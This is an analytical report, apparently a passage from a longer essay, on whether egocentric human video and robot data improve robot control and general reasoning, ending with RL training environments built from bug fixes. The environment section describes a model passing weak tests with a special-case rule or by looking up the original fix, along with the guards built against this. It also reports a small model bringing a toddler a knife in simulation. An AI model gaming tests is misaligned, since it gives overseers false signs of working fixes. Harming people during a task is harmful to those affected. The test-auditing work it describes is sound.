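where W₀ and W_t are the wrist's position and orientation in the room at the start of a short sequence and at time t. If the wearer glances to one side, the hand shifts in the picture but not in the room, so the model doesn't mistake the head movement for an arm movement. The robot's arm commands use the same form.

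The fingers need a further step, retargeting. A program searches for the joint angles that bring the robot's hand closest to the person's without bending any joint past its limit. Zheng and colleagues used a robot hand with 22 joints, so most of the finger movement survives. Many robots have only a two-fingered gripper. For these, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Open-HumanWAM*, reduce the whole hand to one number:

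g = (d − d_closed) / (d_open − d_closed), cut off at 0 and 1

where d is the distance between the tips of the thumb and index finger. If 2 cm counts as closed and 10 cm as open, fingertips 4 cm apart give g = 0.25, a gripper a quarter open. What the other three fingers were doing is lost.

A lot of footage is unusable. Ma and colleagues started with about 104,000 hours and kept 50,000 after removing clips in which the hands were out of view, the tracking jumped or little happened. Where there are no usable movement labels, a model can learn a substitute. *DreamDojo* (2026) describes a model that learned from 44,000 hours of egocentric video using "latent actions", compact codes for what changed from one frame to the next.

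A model trained only on recordings of people still has to learn to control a robot. Zheng and colleagues added a short mid-training stage on 344 tabletop tasks, using about 50 hours of human recordings and 4 hours of robot recordings from cameras in matching positions. They then fine-tuned the model on each test task, usually with 100 teleoperated demonstrations. Claims about training without robot data therefore normally refer only to pretraining.

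### Predicting movements, or movements and video together

The model in *EgoScale* is a vision-language-action model, or VLA. A VLA usually starts as a model trained on pictures and text. It takes camera images and an instruction such as "unscrew the cap from the bottle" and returns a short sequence of movements, but it doesn't have to predict what the bottle will look like afterwards.

A world-action model does have to predict this. DreamZero, the model in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026), starts from a video generator and produces future frames and movements together. In the bottle example, it generates a few frames of the cap turning along with the arm movements that match them. It chooses a movement by inverse dynamics, that is, by working out which movement leads from the present scene to the predicted one. The generator has already learned something about how caps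 turn from web video, so the robot recordings mainly have to teach it how images relate to motor commands. According to the paper, DreamZero can therefore learn from varied recordings of useful work instead of carefully repeated demonstrations, and can attempt new tasks in new places without further training.

This design connects Morris's two candidates because it offers a way to improve robots with web video. Dyna Robotics, which has robots in hotels, restaurants and laundries, compared both designs using the same data and number of training steps. The company reports that at customer sites neither model had seen, 87% of the work by its world-action model, DYNA-2, met the quality standard, compared with 46% for its earlier VLA (Dyna Robotics, 2026). Both models performed nearly perfectly on the company's own premises.

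Generating video while a robot works is slow, and researchers disagree about whether it is necessary. DYNA-2 learns by predicting video but generates none when it controls a robot. In one experiment in *Open-HumanWAM*, a model that could work either way completed 73.4% of familiar simulated tasks using only the current frame, and 82.0% when it generated future frames first.

### What EgoScale found

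In February 2026, Zheng and colleagues published the first of four large experiments on how robot performance changes with the amount of human video. Their full collection had 20,854 hours of video of 6,015 tasks in 9,869 places, such as homes, flower shops and repair shops. Most of the movement labels were imprecise, but 829 hours came from a headset that tracks hands accurately.

The robot had two arms and two five-fingered hands, and the tasks were difficult: rolling up a T-shirt, sliding one card off a tight deck and filing it by colour, picking up fruit with tongs, unscrewing bottle caps, and using a syringe to move liquid from one tube to another. Zheng and colleagues pretrained separate models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of video and fine-tuned each one directly on the tasks, without the matched human and robot recordings. The average task completion score rose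 at every step, from 0.30 with 1,000 hours to 0.71 with 20,000.

The scoring gives partial credit, so a score of 0.71 doesn't mean that the robot finished 71% of its attempts. Picking up a single card earns 0.5 even if the robot never files it. The tests were also small, generally ten attempts per task for each of two training runs.

The loss on human hand movements fell in step with the robot's improvement, following the formula

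L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln(D)

As explained earlier, D has to be in thousands of hours. Each doubling of the data then lowers the loss by about 0.002, and at a million hours the formula gives a loss of 0.003, an eighth of the loss at 1,000 hours. The curve has to flatten before the loss reaches zero. The robot's score also has a ceiling of 1.0, which it would reach at around 170,000 hours if it kept rising at its average rate.

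The matched recordings mattered most when robot data was very scarce. Given one robot demonstration of folding a shirt and 100 human ones, the model trained in both stages succeeded 88% of the time. On a water bottle task, with the same amount of data for each of three bottles, it succeeded 55% of the time. Models that skipped either stage failed. Pretraining on human hands also raised the success rate of a different robot, which had three-fingered hands, by more than 30 percentage points on two tasks.

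When Zheng and colleagues removed finger movements from pretraining and kept only wrist movements, the robot did badly on every task, often gripping tools too weakly or closing its hand too soon. The movements in this data are evidently useful, as well as the images.

*EgoScale* keeps the model and the fine-tuning fixed while varying the hours of human video, so the video clearly helped. It doesn't compare human video with an equal amount of robot data. More hours also bring more places, objects and tasks, and the improvement could come from that variety rather than from the hours themselves.

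### Human video compared with robot data

*HumanScale*, published in June 2026 by a group from four universities and NVIDIA, makes the missing comparison between egocentric video and teleoperated robot recordings. Ma and colleagues pretrained the same world-action model on up to 5,000 hours of one or the other, then fine-tuned every version on the same 1,500 robot demonstrations of 15 tasks. They measured how well each version predicted a robot's movements in recordings it had not seen.

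On the 15 familiar tasks, the loss was similar after human video (0.0067) and robot data (0.0071). On 25 unfamiliar tasks, the loss was lower after human video, at 0.0204 against 0.0254. More robot data didn't help with the unfamiliar tasks, where the loss stayed near 0.025. Even 100 hours of human video gave a lower loss on these tasks, 0.0234, than 5,000 hours of robot data.

In *HumanScale*, pretraining on egocentric human video led to a 20% lower prediction loss on unfamiliar tasks than pretraining on robot data. The abstract makes the advantage look bigger. It reports that, with the same amount of pretraining data, egocentric video leads to a 24% lower loss and to success rates 52.5% and 90% higher on a physical robot. These figures compare pretraining on human video with no robot-related pretraining at all. With familiar objects, the robot succeeded 92.5% of the time after pretraining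 on human video and 40% without it. With new objects, the rates were 90% and 0%. The physical tests did not include a model pretrained on robot data.

Matching the sources by hours also favours human video, because people work faster than teleoperated robots. A hundred hours of human video contained about 45,000 separate actions, compared with only 8,000 in a hundred hours of robot data. Developers pay by the hour, so comparing equal hours is a fair test of which data to buy, but a less fair test of whether a human action teaches a robot as much as a robot action does. The robot data also came from a limited range of laboratory setups, and the flat curve may be due more to this lack of variety than to the data coming from robots.

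*Open-HumanWAM*, a November 2026 follow-up from the same group, measures completed tasks instead of prediction loss, though on a simulated robot. The model was first pretrained on human or robot recordings, then learned 50 tasks from demonstrations in one plain setting, and was tested on those tasks with different backgrounds and tabletops. After pretraining on 5,000 hours of human video, it succeeded 52.3% of the time, compared with 45.6% after 5,000 hours of robot data. Even 1,000 hours of human video was enough to reach 48.2%. With 100 hours of either, robot data did slightly better.

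Ma and colleagues found that adding 45,900 hours of human video to 14,600 hours of robot data raised a physical robot's success rate on 20 tasks from 20% to 30.5% without fine-tuning. For now, human video looks like a good way to supplement a limited supply of robot data, though the robot still failed in most attempts.

### DYNA-2 and a million hours

Dyna Robotics announced DYNA-2 in August 2026. According to gmagazine's summary, its technical report, *Dyna-2: A 1-Million-Hour Scaling Law for World-Action Models*, covers by far the widest range of data. The company pretrained models on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 hours of egocentric video. Each larger dataset contained all of the smaller ones and kept the same proportion of each source, so a change in the mixture can't explain the results. Dyna then fine-tuned each model on 14 physical tasks with at most ten hours of robot data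 per task, using two-fingered grippers, five-fingered hands and a prototype humanoid.

| Hours of human video | Average score, 14 tasks | Turning a key in a lockbox | Untwisting a bottle cap | Fetching a drink | Error on unseen robot data, no fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 0% | 10% | 58% | 0.180 |
| 10,000 | 28% | 0% | 10% | 75% | 0.174 |
| 100,000 | 45% | 0% | 40% | 83% | 0.124 |
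| 1,000,000 | 53% | 90% | 50% | 83% | 0.117 |

The gains in the table are less even than the smooth, predictable improvement "without hitting plateaus" described in the company's announcement. If the average is a plain mean over the 14 tasks, the last increase, from 45% to 53%, equals about 112 points summed across tasks. The lockbox accounts for 90 of those points and the bottle cap for another ten. That leaves an average of roughly one point each for the other twelve tasks, after a tenfold increase in data. The million-hour model was the best on only nine of the 14 tasks.

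The lockbox result is still remarkable because it suggests that a task that looks impossible with 100,000 hours of data can become easy with a million. The averages from a smaller experiment would not show this. Language models have made similar sudden jumps, but one task is weak evidence that other tasks will improve the same way.

Prediction error fell slowly as the amount of video grew. On recordings of robots that the models had never trained on, Dyna fitted the error as 0.306 × D^(−0.0713), with D in hours. At that rate, halving the error takes about 17,000 times as much video. On human movements, the error fell by only 12% from 1,000 to 1,000,000 hours, whereas the *EgoScale* formula would give a fall of 86% over the same range. The two teams used different data and measured error differently, so the size of this gap may mean little, but the gap is still a good reason not to extrapolate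 the *EgoScale* formula very far.

Dyna designed, ran and scored these tests itself, and it has released neither the model nor the data. The announcement also differs from the technical report in places. It highlights a rise in success from 20% to between 80% and 90%, which *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* traces to one manufacturing task. The newsletter notes that 27 of the 39 tasks behind the prediction results come from a public dataset, so outsiders could check part of the work. It also reports a similar result from the Chinese company JD, which tested its own model and found that robot scores kept rising with more human video, up to about 53,000 hours.

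### Variety and movement labels

*Open-HumanWAM* is easier to check, because the group released its 50,000 hours of data, its code and its models. The main experiment varied the amount of human video from 100 hours to 50,000, again with 50 simulated tasks and 50 attempts at each. In the plain setting used for the demonstrations, human video made no difference, and every model succeeded between 87% and 89% of the time. With new backgrounds and tabletops, success was 29.2% without human video, 49.1% with 100 hours and 73.2% with 50,000. When lighting, clutter and table height changed as well, the figures were 7.7%, 21.5% and 42.9%.

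The first 100 hours improved results nearly as much as the next 49,900. From 100 hours on, each tenfold increase added about 8 percentage points in the hardest setting. At that rate, going from 42.9% to 100% would take about seven more tenfold increases, or about 500 billion hours. People upload only about 263 million hours to YouTube in a year. Ma and colleagues also trained the larger models in the series on bigger batches, because small collections stop helping, or start to do harm, if training goes on too long. Part of the gain may therefore come from extra computation.

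On a physical robot, the benefit was again largest in unfamiliar conditions. With a different tablecloth or different lighting, a model trained without human video succeeded in one of 40 attempts across four tasks, while the model trained with 50,000 hours of it succeeded in 27.

To test whether hours or variety mattered, Ma and colleagues built two series of collections that end with the same 5,000 hours. In one, even the 100-hour version covered all 2,288 tasks. In the other, the 100-hour version covered only 62, and larger versions added more. Scores rose more steeply in the second series, mostly because it started lower and both series end at the same point. Ma and colleagues nonetheless take the steeper rise as a reason to increase hours and variety together. A small collection works better if it is varied, and more hours of the same tasks still help.

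Another experiment tested whether the model needs labels showing how the hands moved. After training on 1,000 hours of video without labels, its success rate against new backgrounds was 13.0%, and longer training didn't improve this. Labeling half of the video raised the rate to 34.8%.

One of Dyna's results seems to contradict this. With labelled video fixed at 50,000 hours, adding up to 50,000 hours of unlabelled video cut the error on unseen robots from 0.340 to 0.120. But with 250,000 labelled hours, adding 750,000 unlabelled hours only cut it from 0.100 to 0.084. Together, the experiments suggest that unlabelled video is a useful supplement to labelled video but a poor replacement for it. This limits what robots can learn from YouTube, where most videos don't show the hands from the worker's point of view and none comes with a record of the hands' movements. The finding is also hard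 to reconcile with Dyna's description of its method as training on "pure video", since the company's labels come from tracking hands in three dimensions.

A model can become more robust to changes such as a new tablecloth without becoming more intelligent. On RoboDojo, a harder set of 42 simulated tasks, the model pretrained on 50,000 hours of video of people working succeeded 14% of the time on average. Its success rate was 33% on long sequences of actions, but only 6% on tasks that depend on remembering something and 1.5% on instructions it had seen no demonstrations for. Some of the tasks require simple arithmetic. Ma and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to the model's design, which has no special parts for memory or reasoning. The pretraining did not make up for their absence.

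### Whether robots need touch

Video and joint positions leave out what the hand feels. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum, argued in a September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, that this will keep robots from becoming dexterous by watching people. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. In an experiment Brooks describes, a person with numbed fingertips took about four times as long to light a match, despite seeing normally. Brooks adds that engineers had spent decades learning to record and process sound and images before deep learning made use of them, and that there is no similar tradition for touch.

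Video often shows the effects of force, such as a dented sponge or a taut cable, but not always. A hand holding a glass just firmly enough looks the same as one gripping it twice as hard, so a robot can't learn how hard to grip from video alone. It has to learn that from its own experience, which the fine-tuning demonstrations provide. A few hours of demonstrations may be enough if the model has learned everything else from people.

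Results from 2026 offer some support for this. The robot in *EgoScale* worked a syringe and separated single cards using three cameras and the positions of its joints. DYNA-2 learned to untwist a bottle cap with about ten minutes of robot demonstrations. Brooks could answer that it still failed at the cap half the time, even after a million hours of human video. We can't tell from these experiments how many of the failures came from a lack of touch, because none of them compared the same model with and without touch sensors.

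Other researchers are collecting the missing touch data. *Open-HumanWAM* mentions a model called Being-H0.8 that learns from first-person video and touch together. If Brooks is right, his objection would count against video as the next great source, but it would fit Morris's general thesis, because recordings of touch would themselves be a new data source.

Some useful work doesn't require such a delicate grip. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 and reported a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. If that rate applies to each part, a robot that handles one part a minute will make a mistake about every 25 minutes. Ambi's sorting machines also drop a package a few times an hour, and they remain in use because a person steps in to help. Any robot that can stay on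 a production line with such help will record real work, including the motor commands, for as long as it runs.

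## Whether learning from sight and movement improves general reasoning

Frontier models are general-purpose, so a new data source would start a new paradigm for them only if it improved their work outside its own domain. A robot that packs car parts reliably is valuable, but that skill alone would not meet this standard. Web text met it because learning to predict it made models better at translation, arithmetic and programming. Video or robot data would do the same if learning how objects fall and how hands move made a model better at proofs, programs or long plans.

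### The case for a general gain

The best-known defenders of this idea are Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, and Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of ImageNet and co-founded World Labs, a company that builds world models. Taken together, their arguments have four premises:

1. Children learn how the world works mainly by looking and acting, before they can read.
2. This experience contains far more data than the text a language model trains on.
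3. Much of what it teaches does not appear in any text.
4. Abstract reasoning grows out of this knowledge of space, objects and causes.

LeCun supplies most of the first three. He often points out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice and a ten-year-old can clear a dinner table without training, while AI systems that pass the bar exam can do neither. Li supplies the fourth in her November 2025 essay *From Words to Worlds*, where she describes spatial intelligence as the scaffolding of human thought and calls current language models "wordsmiths in the dark". Her examples include Eratosthenes, who worked out the size of the Earth from shadows, and Watson and Crick, who found the structure of DNA by building physical models.

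The first three premises imply that a model would learn something new from sight, but only the fourth implies that it would get better at anything else. Li's examples give the fourth limited support. Both discoveries were about shapes. Eratosthenes' calculation also fits into one sentence, and a language model can do it easily: the shadow in Alexandria showed an angle of a fiftieth of a circle, so the Earth's circumference is fifty times the distance to the city where there was no shadow. Li could fairly reply that the hard part was thinking of using shadows.

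LeCun also thinks that new data would not be enough. Since 2022 he has argued that general intelligence requires models that predict learned features instead of the next token, as V-JEPA 2 does. If he is right, the next paradigm needs a new kind of model as well as a new data source, so Morris's thesis is only partly right.

### From bytes to useful information

LeCun put numbers on the second premise in early 2024. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. The two optic nerves have about two million fibres, and at ten bytes per second each, they carry 20 million bytes per second:

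58 million seconds × 20 million bytes per second ≈ 1.2 × 10^15 bytes

LeCun compared this with 2 × 10^13 bytes of text for a large language model, which means the child had received more than fifty times as much data. Later that year he was using one byte per fibre per second, which lowers the child's total to about 10^14 bytes. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining text comes to about 6 × 10^13 bytes, at four bytes per token, so by LeCun's revised figure the child has received about twice as much data as the model.

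These figures also measure how much data the optic nerve carries, not how much anyone learns from it. At the revised rate, a child's brain receives about 29 billion bytes during four hours in a playroom, roughly as much as all the text of English Wikipedia. Most of those bytes repeat what the eye sent a moment earlier. LeCun argues that learners need this redundancy, since a model can learn by prediction only if some parts of the data depend on others. He is right that a model would learn nothing from pure noise. But this shows only that a model can learn from redundant data, not that a byte of it is as useful for learning as a byte of text.

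Some evidence suggests that the number of bytes matters very little. Nicholas Saunderson lost his sight to smallpox at about the age of one and became Lucasian Professor of Mathematics at Cambridge in 1711. His case suggests that reasoning does not depend on the optic nerve data that LeCun counts, though it may still depend on experience of the world, since Saunderson had touch, hearing and movement. Most walking robots, even those that do backflips, also control their movements without cameras, as the roboticist Deva Ramanan points out in *Visual General Intelligence* (Kataoka, Fukuhara and colleagues, 2026), a white paper by computer vision researchers. They rely on sensors in their joints, which produce far less data than a video camera.

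The video experiment by Hwang and colleagues is a rough test of how much a model can learn from hours of footage alone. Its gains levelled off after about 47,000 hours, three times as long as the four-year-old in LeCun's example has been awake, and the model still understood the physical world far less well than a four-year-old does. But it saw only occasional frames, and it could not choose where to look or pick anything up. If a child learns much more from fewer hours, that may be because the child can act or learns in a better way, rather than because of the amount of data.

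### What predicting text copies

In *Language Models in Plato's Cave* (2025), Sergey Levine, a Berkeley roboticist who co-founded the robotics company Physical Intelligence, gives a different explanation for the success of text, which suggests that the success may not carry over to video. He questions the argument that because language models learn by a simple algorithm and end up with abilities that resemble those of the human mind, perhaps the mind learns by a similar algorithm. If so, that algorithm should work at least as well on video.

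Levine suggests that language models instead take a shortcut. People learned about the world through experience and then wrote down the results of their thinking. A model that predicts this writing copies some of the thinking without having to discover how people acquired it. He compares training on text to a very indirect way of scanning human brains. A model that predicts video can't take this shortcut, because a camera records the world rather than people's thoughts about it. Levine thinks this explains why video models had not produced results like those of language models.

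When a model is trained on a worked solution to 3x + 5 = 20, the best way to predict what follows "3x = 15, so x =" is to divide 15 by 3, as the writer did, so the loss rewards the reasoning step itself. Predicting the next frame of a video of an overflowing glass requires some knowledge of how water behaves, but there is no obvious reason why this would help the model with algebra.

The distinction is less clear than Levine suggests. Many videos show people solving problems, such as repair tutorials, lectures and recordings of programmers' screens, and egocentric video consists almost entirely of people acting on their decisions. But those decisions take up very little of the picture. If a teacher is writing a solution on a whiteboard and each frame takes 576 tokens, the next digit might affect one or two of them, while the rest show the wall, the teacher's sleeve and the digits already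 written. A model can predict nearly all of these tokens correctly and still get the algebra wrong. A transcript of the lesson would concentrate the reasoning, but the model would then be learning from text rather than video.

Levine's argument also applies only to learning by prediction. AlphaGo Zero learned to plan many moves ahead without copying anyone, because it could learn from its wins and losses, which the rules of Go determine. A robot might likewise learn, through trial and error, kinds of reasoning that it would not learn from watching.

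Researchers at MIT have drawn a more hopeful conclusion than Levine from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of objects on a wall. For Levine, text is the shadow of the human mind. Under the MIT group's "Platonic representation hypothesis", which Quanta Magazine described in January 2026, text and pictures are both shadows of the same world, and models trained on either are coming to represent that world in similar ways. The group infers that pictures should help in training a better language model, but one could just as well infer that language models already have much of what pictures would teach them. The similarity was also modest. The group compared which pictures a vision model placed close together with which of their captions a language model placed close together, and the most similar pairs of models shared only about 16% of nearest neighbours.

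### Whether it is enough to combine the senses

In *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025), Benjamin Spiegel, then a doctoral student at Brown University, accepts that intelligence needs experience of the physical world but denies that adding video and robot data to today's models would provide it. Two people can play a whole game of Othello with pen and paper because the game consists of symbols, but nobody can sweep a floor that way. A model might therefore learn Othello from a list of moves, while descriptions alone would not fully teach it to sweep.

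Spiegel also doubts that predicting text gives a model much understanding of what the text describes. A model could learn to reject "the fridge is in the apple" from rules about which nouns may go where, without any idea of size. Even a model trained on Othello moves used rules of thumb that fail in some games, such as treating one square as empty unless its name had appeared before a neighbouring square's.

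The usual remedy is to train separate networks for text, pictures and actions and connect them through a shared set of internal vectors. Spiegel argues that this joins the senses in the wrong place. A picture can have many correct captions, and a robot can carry out an instruction in many ways, so no single vector captures what they have in common. Each output network fills in the missing details in its own way, and the system may never form one coherent concept of, say, a cup. He would prefer one system for all perception and one for all action, so that the differences between the senses emerge during learning.

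Part of this objection is about designs that developers have begun to change. The models of Wu and colleagues read image patches directly, without a separately trained vision network. The part about rules of thumb is less convincing now, at least for mathematics. However language models work internally, they produced a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Spiegel's doubts about physical tasks have held up better, as the robot tests described below show.

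Robert Geirhos of Google DeepMind, one of the researchers who tested Veo 3, makes the strongest reply to Levine. In his contribution to the paper by Kataoka and colleagues, he argues that what a model learns depends on how hard its training task is. A network that only has to label photographs can answer "cow" whenever there is grass, but one that has to generate the scene must get the cow, the light and the shadows right, so it has to learn a lot about the world. He expects large video models to do for vision what large language models did for text.

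Geirhos defines visual intelligence as the ability to solve any visual task, from perception to reasoning, without separate training for each. A model could gain this ability, which would be an enormous advance in computer vision, without getting any better at algebra or programming. Solving mazes frame by frame, as Veo 3 did, is a kind of reasoning, but both the problem and its solution are visible.

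Yuki Asano, another contributor, holds a view closer to Li's. He thinks an intelligent system should discover depth, motion and containment first and learn language later, as an interface to what it has learned. He doesn't think a bigger transformer trained in the current way will do this, though he would be happy to be wrong. Like LeCun, he wants a new method. He describes a system with several kinds of memory that learns continuously as it looks around.

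### What leading models fail to see

Tests show a gap in frontier models that visual data might fill. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a row that have no steam rising from them, or naming the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly in a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently over repeated attempts and close variants of a question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with these questions than with text.

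The 73% partly reflects how the team chose the questions. Each set of variants began with a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so the test concentrates on known weaknesses. The 73% is also the share of a small number of mistakes that were visual. If the same share holds for the five best models, they made visual errors in only about 1.5% to 3% of their attempts.

Other tests find the same weakness in harder tasks. *HumanSightBench* (2026) has 2,876 short questions that people can reliably answer by looking, in seven categories from reading text to tracking objects, and models show consistent weaknesses on them. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorts 8,573 failures by 24 models on intuitive visual tasks. In 53% of the failures, the model misread something visible in the picture, and in another 41% it failed to infer something the picture only implied. Errors in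 abstract reasoning caused only 5%. When at least five models failed a task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason, as one would expect if they all lacked the same kind of training.

These failures do not show that the models reason badly, because a model that miscounts the mugs can still add correctly. More reasoning cannot help a model that has misread the picture. But better perception would improve performance on some tasks that people would call reasoning. *TuringSpace* (2026) tests models on interactive puzzles like those that websites use to block bots. Misreading the screen caused 57.1% of failures, most often because the model misjudged depth. Even in puzzles that require mentally rotating, folding or cutting an object, perception errors caused 35 of 63 failures. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, failed 97 of its 375 attempts, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon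 failed 153. Perception errors made up 39 of Gemini's 56 additional failures.

So Li is probably right about reasoning that involves space, but the results suggest that abstract reasoning doesn't depend on good spatial perception. Kelly and colleagues contrast the failures on their test with recent advances in mathematics, including the proof by Anthropic's Claude that extended to the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Models produced such proofs while still miscounting objects in photographs, though better spatial perception might still help them.

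### Language models in control of robots

The evidence from robots mostly shows transfer in the opposite direction, from the web to the physical world. In 2023, Google trained a model that already knew text and pictures from the web to produce robot movements. Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* describes a test in which the model's developers put a can of Coke near three photographs and told the robot to move the can to Taylor Swift. It did so, although she had never appeared in the robot data. In Patel's *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* (2025), Levine, who builds robots for a living, says that language models have given robots common sense, such as a reasonable guess about what happens when someone walks past a "slippery floor" sign.

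By late 2026, general models could themselves control robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a test in which models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model had five practice episodes per task, kept only the notes and code it had written, and was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes.

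The successes were very uneven across tasks. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that all nine models got full marks for steering around packages in a warehouse, and that Astra also got full marks on the tasks with a toy piano, an abacus and a conveyor belt. If Astra succeeded in all ten episodes of each, these four tasks account for 40 of its 61 successes, and it succeeded in only 21 of the 60 episodes of the other six. No model put any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models placed five dishes in total. A separate controller, not the models, kept the robot balanced.

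Learning from text and learning from video can be compared on RoboDojo, the simulated benchmark on which Ma and colleagues' video-trained model succeeded only 14% of the time. GPT-6 Astra briefly had the highest average score of any model. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* explains that the model excelled at tasks requiring "book smarts", such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but struggled with precise movements. The best specialised robot models had the opposite strengths.

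This is what we would expect if training on each source mainly improved skills in its own domain, but the comparison is far from controlled. Astra is presumably a much larger model, and OpenAI has not published what it trained on. Astra's spatial skills improved along with its ability to operate computers and make 3D models, so new visual training may well have contributed. Astra is also slow, stopping for seconds at a time to work out its next movement, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*.

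Speed was a problem for earlier models too. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) estimated that controlling a walking robot's joints in real time takes about 83 commands per second, while language models could give one every few seconds. Even when the simulation was paused while the models decided, none of those tested got a humanoid to stand up from the floor. When the models moved a robot arm directly, their success rates on kitchen tasks ranged from 0 to 5.5%. They did far better when they supervised a network that had already learned to control the arm. Overall, the supervised network still did slightly worse than the network alone, but the strongest language models helped with tasks the network could not do by itself.

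General models have improved quickly since then. Language models now rank first and second in an index compiled by the robot-testing company Playground, ahead of every dedicated robot model. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the leading model's odds of success on precision tasks rose 21-fold in three months, after a year without measurable progress. Fixing some of the remaining failures may not require better models. In an experiment that Laurente-Ticong describes, Astra stood three bottles upright in five of ten attempts with the original control software. With an improved version, it succeeded in all ten and took a quarter of the time.

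Models still do poorly on longer jobs. In Robots' Last Exam, a simulated test from November 2026, nine models attempted 16 complete workflows in places such as cafés, shops and laboratories. According to Báo Mới's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 completed five with free-floating grippers, but no model completed any with a realistic robot body. Fable finished 46 of 80 short tasks when they were tested separately.

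Good judgement in text does not always carry over to a robot. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) gave five Claude models the same everyday situations as written scenarios and as simulated robot tasks in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*. The models nearly always behaved well in the written scenarios, but when the small model Haiku 5.5 controlled the robot, it brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Failures like this often happened because the models did not understand their surroundings. Embodied data could therefore make existing reasoning far more useful in the physical world, even if it did not improve the reasoning itself.

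### Experiments that measure transfer directly

Kataoka and colleagues acknowledge that in models that handle both text and pictures, it is hard to tell which abilities come from visual experience and which from language. The clearest evidence comes from training the same model with and without the new data, then testing both versions on tasks unrelated to that data.

Most measured effects of video and robot data on general reasoning are close to zero or slightly negative. Video had no clear effect on text prediction or mathematics in experiments by Tong and colleagues and by Hwang and colleagues. The one gain in planning was in planning routes from a robot's camera images, a task close to what video shows. An earlier Google project, PaLM-E (2023), trained language models on robot tasks and pictures together with text. This helped with the robot tasks, but the version with 12 billion parameters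 lost 87% of its performance at generating language. The largest version, with 562 billion parameters, also got worse at language, but only by 4%, so larger models seem able to learn from robot data without much harm.

Chengxu Zhuang, Evelina Fedorenko and Jacob Andreas found in *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes* (2023) that pictures helped small models learn word meanings when the models had little text, but the benefit nearly disappeared when they had more. Text describes the visible world at such length that a model with enough of it may learn little more about word meanings from pictures, and frontier models train on trillions of tokens.

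The most encouraging result comes from *Play to Generalize* (2025), in which Yunfei Xie and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an open model with 7 billion parameters to play simple arcade-style games such as Snake. The model got better at mathematics questions that involve pictures, although the games contained no equations or diagrams. This is real transfer from a visual task to mathematics, but it may have little to do with space or movement. The training may mainly have changed the model's style of answering, for instance by getting it to think for longer first, as may also have happened in the experiment in which Morris and colleagues adjusted just 13 numbers.

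## The rival candidate: more learning from checkable tasks and experience

The model that got better at mathematics by playing Snake used reinforcement learning on a task with a score. Developers can score many other tasks, most of which involve neither video nor robots. Morris ruled out better reinforcement learning as the source of the next leap, but developers have since invested heavily in it, giving models more work to practise on, in more fields and for longer at a time.

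They do this by building environments. Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments* describes an environment as a task, a harness (the software the model acts through) and a rubric for grading the result, and calls building environments the new data labelling.

### From a bug report to a reward

Suppose a calendar program has a bug: a meeting that repeats on the 31st disappears in months with only 30 days. The program's authors fixed the bug years ago and added tests to confirm the fix. An AI developer can turn this old fix into a training task, which *SWE-World* (2026) defines as

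I = (R, b, d, U)

where R is the repository that holds the program's files, b is the version saved just before the fix, d is the bug report, and U is the set of tests that a correct fix must pass. The developer restores version b on an isolated virtual computer and installs everything the program needs. At this point the new tests should fail, and they should pass once the developer adds the original fix.

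*KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) warns that a command finishing without an error doesn't prove the intended tests ran. The KAT-Coder team also deletes the repository's history so that a model can't look up the original fix there.

The tests may be unfair or too easy. If the bug report doesn't specify what should happen in a short month, moving the meeting to the 30th or the 1st would be reasonable, but the tests may accept only one. If the tests cover only April, a model can pass by writing a special rule for April. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two AI judges that look for these faults. One checks that the bug report justifies everything the tests require, and the other checks that the tests enforce the requested behaviour.

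The model then receives the bug report and the files. It reads code, runs commands and edits files, perhaps over hundreds of steps, and submits a set of changes, P. The reward is

r = 1 if every required test in U passes under P, and r = 0 otherwise

A fix that passes 11 of 12 tests gets no reward. Training compares the rewards of several attempts at the same task, as with the algebra problem.

*SWE-TRACE* (2026) lists three public collections of such tasks: SWE-Gym with 2,438, R2E-Gym with over 8,000 and SWE-smith with 50,000. The SWE-smith total overstates the variety of its tasks, because they come from only 128 repositories, about 390 bugs per repository. *GLM-5* (2026) describes more than 10,000 environments built to train the Chinese model, using thousands of repositories in nine programming languages.

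### Cost, long tasks and cheating

Building an environment costs money. Mechanize, a company that sells them, argues in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that developers shouldn't economise here, because training on a task is expensive too. It assumes 64 attempts per task, 500,000 tokens per attempt and a price of $15 per million tokens:

64 × 500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480

Using the task in five training runs brings the total to $2,400. Mechanize takes its figure of 64 attempts from DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek's published recipe uses 16 attempts per question, which would lower the totals to $120 for one run and $600 for five.

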